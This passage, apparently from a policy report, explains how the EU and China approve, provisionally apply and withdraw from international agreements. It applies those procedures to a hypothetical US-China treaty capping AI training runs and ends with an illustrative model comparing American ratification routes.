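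The true figure is probably nearer the lower end. Koremenos's objection alone could account for much of the gap, and Trump's withdrawals are little evidence that the treaty form deters a determined president. Senators who had voted for a treaty might still defend the cap after Trump left office. Senators who had voted for a statute might do the same, but a president who needed only 60 votes would have less reason to win over the seven more that a treaty requires.

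## How the European Union concludes an agreement

Article 218 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) sets out one procedure for nearly all the EU's international agreements. The Commission, the EU's executive, usually negotiates. The Council of national ministers takes the formal decisions, but the directly elected European Parliament has to consent to most agreements before the Council can conclude them. No single person can commit the EU to an agreement or withdraw it from one, whereas an American president can act alone to commit the United States to some agreements and to withdraw it from almost any.

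### The steps in Article 218

The Commission first asks the Council for permission to negotiate. If the agreement is mainly about foreign and security policy, the High Representative, the EU's chief diplomat, asks instead. The Council authorises the talks and names a negotiator. It can also issue instructions and appoint a committee that the negotiator must consult. In the example agreement, the United States and China would already have settled the text, so the Council's instructions would mostly concern the terms on which the EU could join.

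Once the text is ready, the Council decides whether to authorise signature. The same decision can allow provisional application before the agreement enters into force. Article 218 gives Parliament no vote on either.

Parliament must consent before the EU can conclude several kinds of agreement, including association agreements, agreements with important budgetary implications, and any agreement in a field where the EU legislates by its ordinary procedure. Under that procedure, Parliament and the Council must both agree on a law. The EU passed its AI Act that way, so an agreement regulating AI companies would almost certainly need Parliament's consent. According to EUmonitor's *Agreement procedure (ACC)*, Parliament decides by a majority of the votes cast and cannot amend the text. In an urgent case, Parliament and the Council can agree on a deadline for the vote.

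For other agreements, the Council need only ask for Parliament's opinion, and may go ahead if the opinion does not arrive in time. Parliament has no vote on agreements that relate exclusively to foreign and security policy. The Council then adopts a decision concluding the agreement, and the EU delivers its instrument to the other parties or the depositary.

The Council normally decides by qualified majority, which the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* defines as at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. Fewer than four states cannot block an agreement, whatever their combined population, so the three largest countries cannot do so by themselves.

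In January 2026, for example, the Council voted to sign a trade agreement with Mercosur, a bloc of Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay. France, Poland, Austria, Hungary and Ireland voted against, and Belgium abstained. Those six countries have slightly less than a third of the EU's population, which was not enough to block the signature, but they could have blocked it if Italy had joined them.

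The Council must approve some agreements unanimously, including association agreements and agreements in fields where EU legislation requires unanimity, such as taxation. Agreements under the foreign and security policy generally require it too. If the Council treated an AI agreement as arms control and placed it under that policy, the Council could avoid a vote in Parliament, but each of the 27 governments would gain a veto.

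Article 218 also lets the Council, when it concludes an agreement, authorise the negotiator to accept later changes that the agreement allows the parties to make by a simplified procedure. The Commission could then agree to a lower cap on training runs without a new vote in Parliament, provided it stayed within the conditions the Council had set.

### Which terms would need 27 ratifications

The EU's competence, its legal power to act in a field, determines whether it can join an agreement alone. It has exclusive competence over some subjects, such as trade, and shares competence over others with its member states. It also gains exclusive competence to make an agreement that could affect its existing common rules or change their scope. If part of an agreement falls within powers that belong only to the member states, they must become parties too. Each member state then has to approve this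 "mixed agreement" under its own constitution.

The AI Act gives the EU a strong claim to act alone on much of the example agreement. The Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission. A promise to pass such reports to the United States and China would directly affect those rules.

The cap on training runs is a harder case. The AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that need extra safeguards, but it sets no maximum. It also excludes research and development before a model goes on the market or into use. A government that wanted its own parliament to vote could therefore argue that the Act does not cover the cap. Even if that argument succeeded, the agreement would not have to be mixed. In 2017 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, confirmed in a dispute over international railway rules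 that the EU may exercise a shared power alone if the required majority in the Council supports it.

The EU could not by itself accept limits on military training runs, because the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. For example, it could not promise that the French armed forces would stay under the cap, or open a German intelligence agency's computers to Chinese inspectors.

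| Term of the example agreement | Who has the power | Would it require a mixed agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports from companies | The EU, through the AI Act | No |
| Cap on companies' training runs | Probably the EU, alone or shared with member states | Not necessarily |
| Inspections of commercial data centres | Probably shared | Not necessarily |
| Cap on military or intelligence training runs | Member states | Yes |
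| Inspections of military or intelligence sites | Member states | Yes |

A mixed agreement is slower because each government signs for itself, so in practice the Council cannot outvote any of them, and all 27 member states must then complete their national approval procedures. In Belgium, regional parliaments may also have to approve. Negotiators who wanted the EU to join quickly would do better to put military training runs in a separate protocol for the member states. Approving the protocol might take years, but few European armed forces are likely to train models anywhere near the size of the largest commercial ones.

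The EU would still need domestic rules to enforce a cap. According to the Council of the EU's *International agreements and the role of the Council*, agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states and rank above its ordinary legislation. But companies would need to know the limit, the fine and the responsible regulator, which Parliament and the Council would have to set out in a regulation. The AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal to entry into force. A short amendment should take much less time, but probably still many months.

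### The Paris Agreement and the agreement with Canada

The EU's approval of the Paris Agreement shows that the procedure can move quickly in its final stages. The EU signed the agreement in April 2016, and the Commission proposed in June that the EU conclude it. To enter into force, the agreement needed at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions. By late September, the United States and China had joined, and European governments saw that the agreement could enter into force without them.

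The Paris Agreement was a mixed agreement, so the EU and its member states would normally have waited to deposit their instruments together. On 30 September environment ministers agreed that the EU would not wait for every member state. Parliament consented on 4 October by 610 votes to 38, and the Council adopted its decision within hours. The EU deposited its instrument on 5 October, along with the member states that had finished their own procedures. That was 166 days after signature, but only five days after the ministers' decision. The last member state, the Czech Republic, ratified a year later.

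The shortcut worked because the threshold did not require every European country to join. It would not have been possible if the text had made the EU's participation conditional on ratification by every member state. The Paris Agreement also let the EU set its own target, so governments could postpone the argument over how to divide the emissions cuts among themselves. A common cap on training runs would make such an argument harder to postpone.

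The trade agreement with Canada has taken far longer. The Commission originally considered it a matter for the EU alone, but in July 2016, under pressure from member states, it proposed a mixed agreement. In October the Belgian region of Wallonia, with 3.6 million people, refused to let Belgium sign and forced the cancellation of a summit with Canada's prime minister. The parties signed on 30 October after Wallonia received further assurances. Parliament consented in February 2017, and most of the agreement has applied provisionally since 21 September 2017.

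Ten member states had still not ratified the agreement at the start of 2025. Cyprus's parliament voted against it in 2020, and the French Senate did so in 2024. Neither vote ended provisional application. The Council had said that provisional application would end only if a country's ratification failed permanently and its government notified the EU, and neither government gave that notice. Governments that dislike the agreement have therefore been able to leave it in place without approving it.

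After nine years, provisional application has proved quite durable, but it covers only part of the text. It leaves out the new court for disputes between investors and governments, which will start work only if every member state ratifies. Either side can also end provisional application with one to two months' notice, while leaving the agreement after it has fully entered into force would take 180 days.

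### Starting before Parliament has voted

An agreement that the EU makes alone can apply almost immediately after signing. The EU and the United Kingdom signed their post-Brexit trade agreement on 30 December 2020 and began applying it provisionally two days later, because the old arrangements expired at the end of the year. As an association agreement, it needed unanimity in the Council, but no government wanted to be responsible for disruption at the ports. The European Parliament consented in April 2021, and the agreement entered into force on 1 May.

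The danger is that Parliament may later refuse its consent. As *Navigating Art. 218 TFEU* explains, Parliament had little say over most agreements until the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009. The day before it did, the Council signed an agreement giving American investigators access to data on European bank transfers. The agreement began to apply provisionally on 1 February 2010. Ten days later, Parliament ended it by rejecting it over privacy. A revised version entered into force that August.

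Members of Parliament might react in the same way if the Commission began sending companies' incident reports to Beijing before Parliament had voted. The Commission could reduce this risk by asking for members' views before the agreement is signed. It could also, at first, limit provisional application to less sensitive terms, such as a hotline between regulators.

### A request to the Court of Justice

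Under Article 218(11), Parliament, the Council, the Commission or any member state can ask the Court of Justice whether a planned agreement is compatible with the EU's treaties. If the Court finds it incompatible, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the parties amend it or the member states revise the treaties.

The Mercosur agreement is now before the Court. The Council authorised negotiations in 1999 for an association agreement, which would have needed unanimity and national ratifications. In September 2025 the Commission instead presented two texts. One is a broad partnership agreement that all 27 member states must ratify. The other is an interim trade agreement covering only subjects within the EU's exclusive competence, so it needs only a qualified majority in the Council and Parliament's consent. The EU and Mercosur signed both on 17 January 2026.

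Four days later Parliament voted by 334 to 324 to consult the Court. In its *Request for opinion from the Court of Justice* (2026), Parliament objects that the split deprived national parliaments of a vote on trade, and notes that the Council had said in 2018 that the Mercosur agreement would remain mixed. Parliament also questions a clause that lets one side seek compensation when the other side's laws reduce its expected trade benefits, even if those laws do not break the agreement.

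Parliament will not vote on consent to the EU-Mercosur agreement until it has the Court's opinion (Barcos, 2026, *European Parliament requests a legal opinion from the EU Court of Justice*). The opinion may not arrive until early 2028, about two years after the request (MercoPress, 2026, *EU-Mercosur deal, six months on*). That is close to the usual pace: the Court took 22 months to give its opinion on a trade agreement with Singapore and almost 20 to answer Belgium's question about the Canada agreement.

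The Commission went ahead without waiting, and the interim agreement has applied provisionally since 1 May 2026, 104 days after signature. Poland sued to annul the Council's decision and asked for an immediate suspension. On 29 September the Vice-President of the Court of Justice refused the suspension because Poland had not shown that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable damage (Court of Justice of the EU, *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland's application*, 2026). The annulment case continues.

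Dimitrakos (2026), in *The Haunted EU-Mercosur Agreement*, accepts that provisional application is lawful but doubts that it is appropriate while both the Court's approval and Parliament's consent are uncertain. An adverse opinion would formally prevent only entry into force, but Dimitrakos finds it hard to see how the EU could keep applying a text that had failed the Court's review. This objection to provisional application has force for Mercosur, where waiting two more years would do limited damage, but it would be weaker for a training cap, because companies could use that time to train the models that the agreement was meant to prevent.

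An AI agreement could easily prompt a request for the Court's opinion. The Court has been strict about outside bodies that might interpret EU law, and a joint panel deciding whether European companies had broken the cap might do so. In 2014 the Court rejected the terms on which the EU was to join the European Convention on Human Rights, and negotiators took until 2023 to agree on a revised text. A member state that opposed the AI agreement could ask for an opinion even if the Council had outvoted it. Article 218 does not require the Council to wait, but some governments and members of Parliament might be unwilling to vote before the Court had answered.

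### The AI convention already in the procedure

The EU has taken one AI treaty through all these steps. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, drafted a framework convention meant to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In June 2024 the Commission proposed that the EU sign it. The Council of the EU agreed on 28 August, and the EU signed on 5 September, the day the convention opened for signature.

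The European Commission took the next formal step almost nine months after signature, with its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) of 3 June 2025. The Council had a draft decision ready in July. Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council adopted the decision on 21 April, and the EU ratified on 15 May, 617 days after signature.

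The EU was slow to approve the convention, even though approval was easy. The EU needed no new law, because the AI Act already covers most of what the convention requires, and the Council needed only a qualified majority. Like many treaties in the US Senate, the convention had few determined opponents, but it also had no deadline, and nobody had a reason to hurry.

The EU is also the only party so far. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification. The text published by the Council of Europe (2024) requires five, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from countries that are. The convention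 takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait following the fifth ratification. Even if all four came in December 2026, it would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

The legal reasoning is more useful than the timetable for judging a future AI agreement. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) states that the convention and the AI Act "coincide to a large extent", which gives the EU exclusive competence, so no member state has signed separately. Under the decision, the Commission must take no position on national security when the parties meet, and the division of powers must be assessed afresh for any future AI agreement.

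The member states kept open the possibility of joining the convention themselves. If the EU cannot get the 27 votes it wants in the convention's oversight body, the Commission should propose letting the member states join alongside the EU. They may want a similar arrangement in an AI agreement with the United States and China, where a single European vote would give them less influence than they think their combined weight deserves.

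The convention itself could not serve as a training cap. It leaves out national defence, does not oblige parties to apply it to national security activities, and mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use. These exclusions allowed the EU to join alone, but they cover most of what the example agreement is supposed to control.

| Agreement | European parties | Signed | First applied | EU's final consent |
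|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | EU and member states | April 2016 | November 2016 | October 2016 |
| Canada trade agreement | EU and member states | October 2016 | September 2017, provisionally | Waiting for national ratifications |
| UK trade agreement | EU | December 2020 | January 2021, provisionally | April 2021 |
| AI convention | EU | September 2024 | Not yet | May 2026 |
| Mercosur interim agreement | EU | January 2026 | May 2026, provisionally | Waiting for the Court and Parliament |

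If the EU signed the example agreement in mid-December, it would consent at the end of May 2027 if it moved as fast as it did on the Paris Agreement, or in August 2028 if it moved at the pace of the AI convention. Political urgency explains much of this difference. An American and Chinese cap already in force would probably create some urgency, especially if European companies feared losing access to American chips or models if the EU stayed outside.

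### Leaving the Energy Charter Treaty

The Energy Charter Treaty, signed in 1994, lets foreign investors bring claims against governments that harm their energy investments. It became unpopular in Europe after companies used it to challenge climate policies, such as the Dutch plan to close coal power stations. Negotiators agreed on a reform in 2022, but Germany, France, Spain and the Netherlands withheld their support that November, and the Council could not reach a qualified majority to accept it.

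The EU could not leave quickly either. In July 2023 the Commission proposed that the EU and all its member states withdraw together, but some governments wanted to stay in a reformed treaty. In the spring of 2024 the Council agreed on a compromise under which the EU would leave, while member states that wished to stay could do so and support the reform. Parliament consented to the withdrawal on 24 April by 560 votes to 43, and the Council adopted the decision on 30 May. The treaty required a year's notice, so the exit took effect on 28 June 2025, almost two years after the Commission's proposal. Investments made before that date remain protected for another twenty years.

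Article 218 does not say how the EU should withdraw from an agreement. In this case the institutions followed the same steps as for conclusion: a proposal from the Commission, Parliament's consent and a qualified majority in the Council. The reasoning is that withdrawing changes the EU's legal obligations as much as joining does, so it should need the same approval. This is close to Harold Koh's "mirror principle", which American presidents do not follow.

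Countries with just over 35 per cent of the EU's population can block it from joining an agreement or from leaving one it has already joined, so the voting rule favours whatever is already in place. France, for example, will elect a new president in April 2027. If the winner opposed an AI agreement that the EU had concluded alone, France could not leave it separately and would need the support of at least 14 other governments and the European Parliament to take the EU out.

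A mixed agreement gives a member state more freedom. France, Germany and Poland all left the Energy Charter Treaty in December 2023, before the EU had decided whether to leave, and other member states remained parties after the EU left. If the example agreement covered military training runs, a new French government could probably withdraw France's consent to that part, but the EU's cap on companies would still apply in France.

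Suspension is much easier than withdrawal. The Council can suspend an agreement by qualified majority, on a proposal from the Commission or the High Representative, and Parliament has no vote. In September 2022 the Commission proposed suspending an agreement that made it easier for Russians to get visas. The Council agreed three days later, and the suspension took effect three days after that. If China stopped admitting inspectors, the EU could stop sending it incident reports almost as quickly, provided the agreement or the general law of treaties allowed this.

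## How China approves an agreement

China's procedure has about as many steps as the EU's, but the Communist Party controls every body that takes part, whereas in the EU several independent institutions can stop an agreement. China's rules are therefore much more useful for predicting how fast it could consent than whether it would.

Under Article 67 of China's Constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPCSC) decides whether to ratify or end treaties and important agreements. The president carries out those decisions under Article 81. Article 89 gives the State Council, the cabinet led by the premier, the power to conclude agreements. The NUS Centre for International Law's *Compilation of Constitutional and Legislative Provisions on Treaty Practice* (2012) includes Articles 81 and 89 in English.

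The detailed rules for approving treaties come from the NPC Standing Committee's *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990) and from measures that the State Council adopted in October 2022, which took effect in January 2023. The measures have 36 articles, which include deadlines for submitting signed treaties to the State Council, according to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties (2022)*. The government had published a different draft in 2017. Chang (2024), in *The Core of Observing the Conclusion of Treaties and Agreements*, notes that the public never learned how that draft became the final measures.

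The 1990 law appears to be unchanged. It is not among the 130 projects in the NPCSC's legislative plan for 2023 to 2028, which NPC Observer, a website that follows the Chinese legislature, translated in full. But the plan isn't binding, and China Daily's *Focus on laws related to foreign affairs* (2026) described foreign-affairs laws as a focus of the legislature's work in April, so the legislature could still revise the 1990 law.

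### Which agreements need a vote

Article 7 of the 1990 law requires the NPCSC's approval for political treaties, such as those on friendship or peace, and for agreements on territory, extradition and judicial assistance. It also covers any agreement that conflicts with Chinese law, any that the parties have agreed must be ratified, and an open-ended group of "other" agreements. The 2022 measures specify ten types, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022).

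Outside that list, the State Council approves an agreement if its own rules or the agreement's text require approval. It can also accept a multilateral treaty that contains an acceptance clause. All other agreements take effect without either body's approval, and the responsible ministry only has to file the text. By Chang's count, China has signed more than 20,000 bilateral treaties, and the NPCSC can only have voted on a small share of them.

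| Who approves | Main types of agreement | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| NPCSC | Political treaties; conflicts with Chinese law; texts that require ratification | The full example agreement |
| State Council | Other agreements that call for approval; multilateral treaties open to acceptance | Incident reports from companies, in a text without a ratification clause |
| Neither | Agreements within a ministry's existing powers | A hotline between two regulators |

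The example agreement needs the NPCSC's approval because its text requires ratification. Even without that requirement, the inspections would probably make approval necessary, since admitting American officials to Chinese data centres could conflict with China's laws on state secrets and data.

Negotiators could avoid the NPCSC by dropping the inspections and the ratification clause. The State Council alone approved the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a trade agreement among fifteen Asian and Pacific countries. The "phase one" trade deal that China signed with the first Trump administration in January 2020 took effect thirty days later without an NPCSC vote. But the NPCSC can act within weeks, so avoiding it would save little time. The State Council also doesn't command the armed forces, which answer to the Central Military Commission, so its approval alone would be a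 weak basis for a cap on military training runs.

The text should also make clear that it covers Hong Kong. If the cap did not apply there, a mainland company could move its largest training run to Hong Kong. Under the 2022 measures, treaties on diplomacy or defence apply in Hong Kong automatically, but the central government asks for Hong Kong's views on multilateral treaties.

### From signature to ratification

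Chinese officials do much of the checking before a treaty is signed, whereas an American president can sign one that no senator has read. The State Council approves China's draft and must approve it again if negotiators change it significantly. Ministry lawyers review the provisions and consult the Ministry of Justice about conflicts with Chinese law or existing treaties. Officials must also report a treaty to the Party's Central Committee before concluding it if it involves vital national interests, as an AI agreement with the United States surely would.

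After signature, the Foreign Ministry submits the treaty to the State Council, sometimes jointly with another ministry. The State Council reviews it and sends it to the NPC Standing Committee (NPCSC). The Council of Chairpersons, made up of the NPCSC's leaders, decides whether to put it on the agenda. The *Rules of Procedure of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress* (2022) require proposals to arrive at least ten days before an ordinary session.

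The legislature's Foreign Affairs Committee then examines the treaty and can report back during the same session. A treaty can therefore pass faster than a new law, which normally has to wait for a later session. Approval takes a majority of all the NPCSC's members (about 170), so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The leadership can propose postponing the vote if members raise important questions.

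The NPCSC can attach reservations to a treaty. When China ratified the UN Convention against Torture in 1988, it used a reservation to reject a procedure that lets a UN committee investigate reports of systematic torture. American negotiators who want inspections would benefit from a clause that forbids reservations.

Finally, the president signs the instrument of ratification, the foreign minister countersigns it, and the Foreign Ministry exchanges it with the other party or deposits it. The president has no veto. Xi's real influence over treaties comes from leading the Communist Party.

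### How long ratification takes

The NPCSC normally meets every two months, for about a week or less. It can also meet at very short notice. NPC Observer's *NPC Calendar* (2026) records an emergency session called on 2 February for 4 February. If Trump and Xi signed the example agreement in Miami on 15 December, the ten-day rule would barely allow a vote at a session in the last week of December. A session in late February would be more realistic.

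| Agreement | China signed | China approved | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank | June 2015 | November 2015 | 4 months |
| Paris Agreement | April 2016 | September 2016 | 4 months |
| Extradition treaty with Turkey | May 2017 | December 2020 | 3 years 7 months |
| RCEP (State Council) | November 2020 | By April 2021 | 5 months |
| High seas biodiversity agreement | September 2023 | Late 2025 | About 2 years |
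| International Organization for Mediation | May 2025 | June 2025 | 4 weeks |

These cases were selected, so an average of them would mean little. They suggest that China approves an agreement within about five months when its leaders want it soon, and often takes years over others. The bank and the mediation body were both Chinese initiatives. China signed the mediation convention on 30 May 2025, and NPC Observer (2025) reported that its ratification was on the agenda for the session of 24 to 27 June.

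Less urgent treaties wait to be considered alongside domestic business. An extradition treaty with Hungary came up in August 2026 at a session that also considered road safety and healthcare, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The NPC Standing Committee's agenda for October 2020 included a State Council request to ratify new limits on trade in plastic waste, which an international conference had adopted seventeen months earlier.

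China's leadership decided well in advance when to ratify the Paris Agreement. At the signing in April 2016, Vice-Premier Zhang Gaoli announced that China would complete its domestic procedures before the G20 summit in Hangzhou that September. The NPCSC voted to ratify on 3 September, the day before the summit opened. China joined the agreement alongside the United States the same day, 134 days after signing it. At that pace, if China signed an AI agreement in mid-December 2026, it would ratify it at the end of April 2027.

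By contrast, the NPCSC still has not approved the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which China signed in September 1996. By 2000, more than 25 years ago, the government said it had submitted the treaty to the legislature. China announced a halt to its own nuclear tests in July 1996 and says it supports the treaty. Many analysts think it is waiting for the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. That is plausible, since ratifying first would give up the option to resume testing while the United States kept it.

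China could do the same with an AI treaty while the US Senate debated it. China's leaders can leave a treaty pending for decades without a recorded defeat, or revive it as soon as it becomes useful.

### Whether the vote decides anything

Zhang's announcement is good evidence that the NPCSC votes on major treaties after the Party leadership has decided. He could not have promised a date four months ahead if the outcome had been in doubt.

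The NPC Standing Committee's *Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023) puts foreign affairs under the Party's "centralised and unified" leadership and gives a central Party body the job of deciding policy. The Standing Committee's own rules require it to uphold Party leadership, and the Party's central leaders must approve its five-year legislative plans. *Main Contents of China's Treaty Procedure Law*, a Korean survey, notes that China has no opposition party and that its legislature can't be expected to behave like South Korea's. It adds that China does seem to follow the ratification procedure, at least formally.

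The NPCSC occasionally rejects government proposals. In April 1999 an amendment to the Highway Law that would have introduced a fuel tax fell one vote short, mainly because many members abstained. The NPCSC passed a revised version that October. But the tax divided ministries and local governments, and there is no well-known case of the NPCSC voting down a treaty. It would almost certainly approve an agreement that Xi had personally signed.

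The harder negotiations inside China would take place before signature. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes separate agencies for online content, industrial policy, state security and diplomacy, none of which has both the expertise and the authority to judge the risks of advanced models. The diplomats negotiating an agreement may not control the agencies that would have to carry it out. The Party's Central Foreign Affairs Office could help coordinate these agencies, since it implements the leadership's decisions and oversees foreign-related laws, as the Asia Society notes elsewhere. This bargaining could easily take longer than ratification, but it would not count towards speed measured from signature.

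### How China leaves an agreement

Article 19 of the 1990 law requires China to follow the same procedure for amending or leaving an agreement as for concluding it. This is the "mirror principle" that Koh proposed for the United States. If the NPCSC had ratified the AI agreement, the State Council would have to ask it to approve withdrawal, and the president would then act on the NPCSC's decision.

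The rule would probably not slow a determined leadership. The same majority that approved the agreement would approve leaving it, at the next session or an emergency one. The agreement's notice period would last far longer than the domestic procedure.

China has ended an important treaty this way at least once. In April 1979 the NPCSC decided not to extend the 1950 alliance with the Soviet Union, which expired a year later. The two countries had fallen out around 1960 and fought on their border in 1969, so by 1979 the alliance had been meaningless for well over a decade.

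More often, China has stayed in agreements while rejecting or suspending some of their requirements. It ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996 and remains a party, but it rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. In 2017 a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the 1984 declaration with Britain on Hong Kong "no longer has any practical significance", but China never gave notice that it was leaving. Britain regards the declaration as a binding treaty that is still in force.

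Cooperation with the United States has also stopped suddenly. In August 2022, three days after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, arrived in Taiwan, the Foreign Ministry cancelled or suspended eight kinds of contact, including military talks and cooperation on climate change. One of the eight was legal assistance in criminal cases, on which the two countries had a binding agreement. The ministry did not end the agreement, so no NPCSC vote was necessary. The AI dialogue and incident channel would be just as vulnerable to suspension in another crisis over Taiwan.

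Formal withdrawals may become more common. Bu Lu, a law professor at Soochow University, argues in *On Unilateral Withdrawal from International Treaties* that China should stop treating withdrawal as shameful and decide each case by weighing its costs and benefits. Bu also wants Chinese law to spell out the procedure, since Article 19 only refers back to the rules for concluding treaties. A clearer procedure would help other governments too, because they can plan around a formal notice of withdrawal but not around a ministry quietly ending its cooperation.

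### How far to trust a Chinese commitment

One reason to trust a Chinese commitment is that no opposition party can win power and reverse it. China removed presidential term limits from its Constitution in 2018, and the Party's leader has no fixed term limit either. Xi could therefore sign an agreement in December 2026 and still be in office to support it long after Trump leaves. The leadership can also order ministries, provinces and state-owned companies to comply without having to win the 60 votes that most legislation needs in the US Senate.

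China has kept some demanding commitments for a long time. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, on the same day as the United States, and international inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants hundreds of times since. The State Council had already issued rules for those plants in December 1995.

China's approval may not last, because nobody in the country could stop the leadership from changing its mind. Chinese courts are barred from hearing lawsuits against acts of state in diplomacy or defence. Under the 2023 foreign relations law, applying a treaty must not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests, and officials could use this condition to justify ignoring almost any clause they found inconvenient. That justification would not be valid under international law, but no Chinese judge would enforce the agreement against the government.

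Policy can also change completely under the same leader. China enforced its zero-COVID policy for nearly three years, then abandoned most of it within weeks in late 2022. China can predict when the risk of an American reversal will rise, because the date the next president takes office is fixed, but nobody outside the Party leadership knows when Xi will leave or who will follow him.

The phase one trade deal is a less encouraging precedent than the chemical weapons one. China promised to buy an additional $200 billion of American goods and services over 2020 and 2021. The economist Chad Bown calculated that its total purchases reached only 58 per cent of the level it had promised. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, but many economists thought the targets were unrealistic even before it began.

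A Chinese commitment is likely to last as long as the leadership believes it serves China's interests, and ratification adds little to its durability. The NPCSC's vote takes the leadership little effort and does not make it harder to back out later, so it is a weak signal on both of the measures that Martin takes from Fearon (sunk costs and tied hands). American officials would learn more from whether China admitted inspectors and issued the necessary domestic rules.

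### How an agreement would reach Chinese AI companies

China's Constitution does not settle whether treaties apply directly in domestic law. *The Status of International Treaties in China's Legal System* (Zhao, 2010) argues that some treaties apply directly and others through legislation, and that they rank below the Constitution but above ordinary statutes. Part of the legal basis for such arguments has since weakened, because the Civil Code that replaced an older civil law in 2021 omits its general provision giving treaties priority over conflicting civil statutes. The question hardly matters for a training cap, because companies would need a specific limit and a regulator to report to whether or not the treaty applied directly.

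The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and data, would be an obvious choice. According to the Asia Society, generative AI services get clearance mainly through the CAC's filing and registration system. The CAC published draft rules for these services in April 2023, and the final version took effect four months later, on 15 August.

Those rules would not be enough for a cap, however, because they apply to services offered to the public in China and exclude a company's internal research and development. A company could therefore train a model of any size and submit nothing to the CAC until it wanted to release the model. European and American proposals leave a similar gap.

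The CAC could not easily close that gap alone. Under Chinese administrative law, a ministry's rules cannot create a new licence and can impose only limited fines. A State Council regulation can do more, including requiring a licence for large training runs. Only a law passed by the legislature can make an oversized run a crime. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for stronger monitoring of AI risks but do not cap training. The NPCSC's five-year plan leaves room for AI legislation but lists no specific bill.

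The State Council could probably issue a regulation while the NPCSC was considering the agreement. For chemical plants, it issued one even before that stage. China could then apply the cap from the day the agreement took effect, whereas the United States would first need a statute.

Officials can also influence companies without a published rule. In September 2025 the CAC reportedly told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips. A private instruction to stay below the training cap could work just as quickly, but officials could also withdraw it without public notice. American negotiators would have good reason to insist on a published regulation, which would at least make a change of policy visible.

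These rules would not cover military training runs. The armed forces monitor AI through their own channels and take orders from the Central Military Commission, which can issue its own regulations and keep them secret. China could impose a matching cap on its military as soon as the Commission agreed, but the United States might not be able to read the regulation or, without access to military sites, check compliance.

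## Choosing and combining routes for an AI agreement

The times in this table are measured from signature. They come from individual agreements, such as New START and NAFTA, so they give a range rather than a forecast.

| Route | Votes needed | Time to bind | Who can end it | Does it reach companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | 6 to 10 months when urgent; often several years | The president, by notice | Usually only after both houses pass an implementing law |
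| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority of both houses, and usually 60 senators to end a filibuster | 6 to 19 months; sometimes years | The president, by notice; Congress controls the statute | Yes, if the same statute sets the rules |
| Sole executive agreement | None | The same day | The president | No |
| EU conclusion | Usually 15 of 27 governments with 65% of the population, plus a majority in Parliament | 5 to 20 months; provisional application can start within days | The Council, with Parliament's consent | After an EU regulation |
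| NPCSC approval | A majority of the NPCSC's members | 1 to 5 months when leaders want it; otherwise years | The NPCSC, in practice the Party leadership | After a regulation or law |

A president can end an agreement made by any of the three American routes, so the choice among them mostly affects how likely the agreement is to take effect, how soon it would do so, and whether companies have to obey it.

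### Expected months in force

A fast route may produce a commitment that is easy to undo, while a more durable route may never win approval. To compare the routes, suppose that the United States and China sign the example agreement in January 2027 and that China is ready to start whenever the United States is. The comparison covers the 60 months after signing. A new American president takes office in month 24 and either keeps the agreement or ends it immediately. All the probabilities here are invented.

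If the agreement binds in month b, has a probability p of winning approval and a probability r of reversal by the new president, the expected number of months in force is

M = p × [(24 − b) + (1 − r) × 36].

| Approach | Binds in month | Chance of approval | Chance of reversal | Expected months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | 0 | Not needed | 50% | 24 + 0.5 × 36 = 42 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | 6 | 50% | 30% | 0.5 × (18 + 0.7 × 36) = 21.6 |
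| Article II treaty | 12 | 25% | 20% | 0.25 × (12 + 0.8 × 36) = 10.2 |
| Acting alone, then asking Congress | 0, with a vote in month 6 | 50% for the vote | 30% if Congress approves, 50% if not | 24 + 0.6 × 36 = 45.6 |

In the last row, 0.6 is the chance that the agreement survives the new president, averaged over a successful vote and a failed one.

The chance of approval affects the result more than anything else. Even if the new president were certain to drop a sole executive agreement, it would still give 24 months, more than the congressional route's 21.6. A congressional-executive agreement would need a 97 per cent chance of passing to exceed 42 months. A treaty would reach only 40.8 months even if the Senate were certain to approve it, because it would start a year late.

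The ranking changes when a sole executive agreement is very likely to be reversed and Congress is likely to approve a deal. If the next president were certain to drop a sole executive agreement, the congressional route would be better than acting alone once its chance of passing exceeded 56 per cent, and a treaty would be better once its chance exceeded 59 per cent. If both had the same chance of approval, the treaty would do slightly worse than the congressional route, because starting six months later outweighs a risk of reversal that is ten percentage points lower. The treaty's risk of reversal would have to fall to about 13 per cent for the two to be equal.

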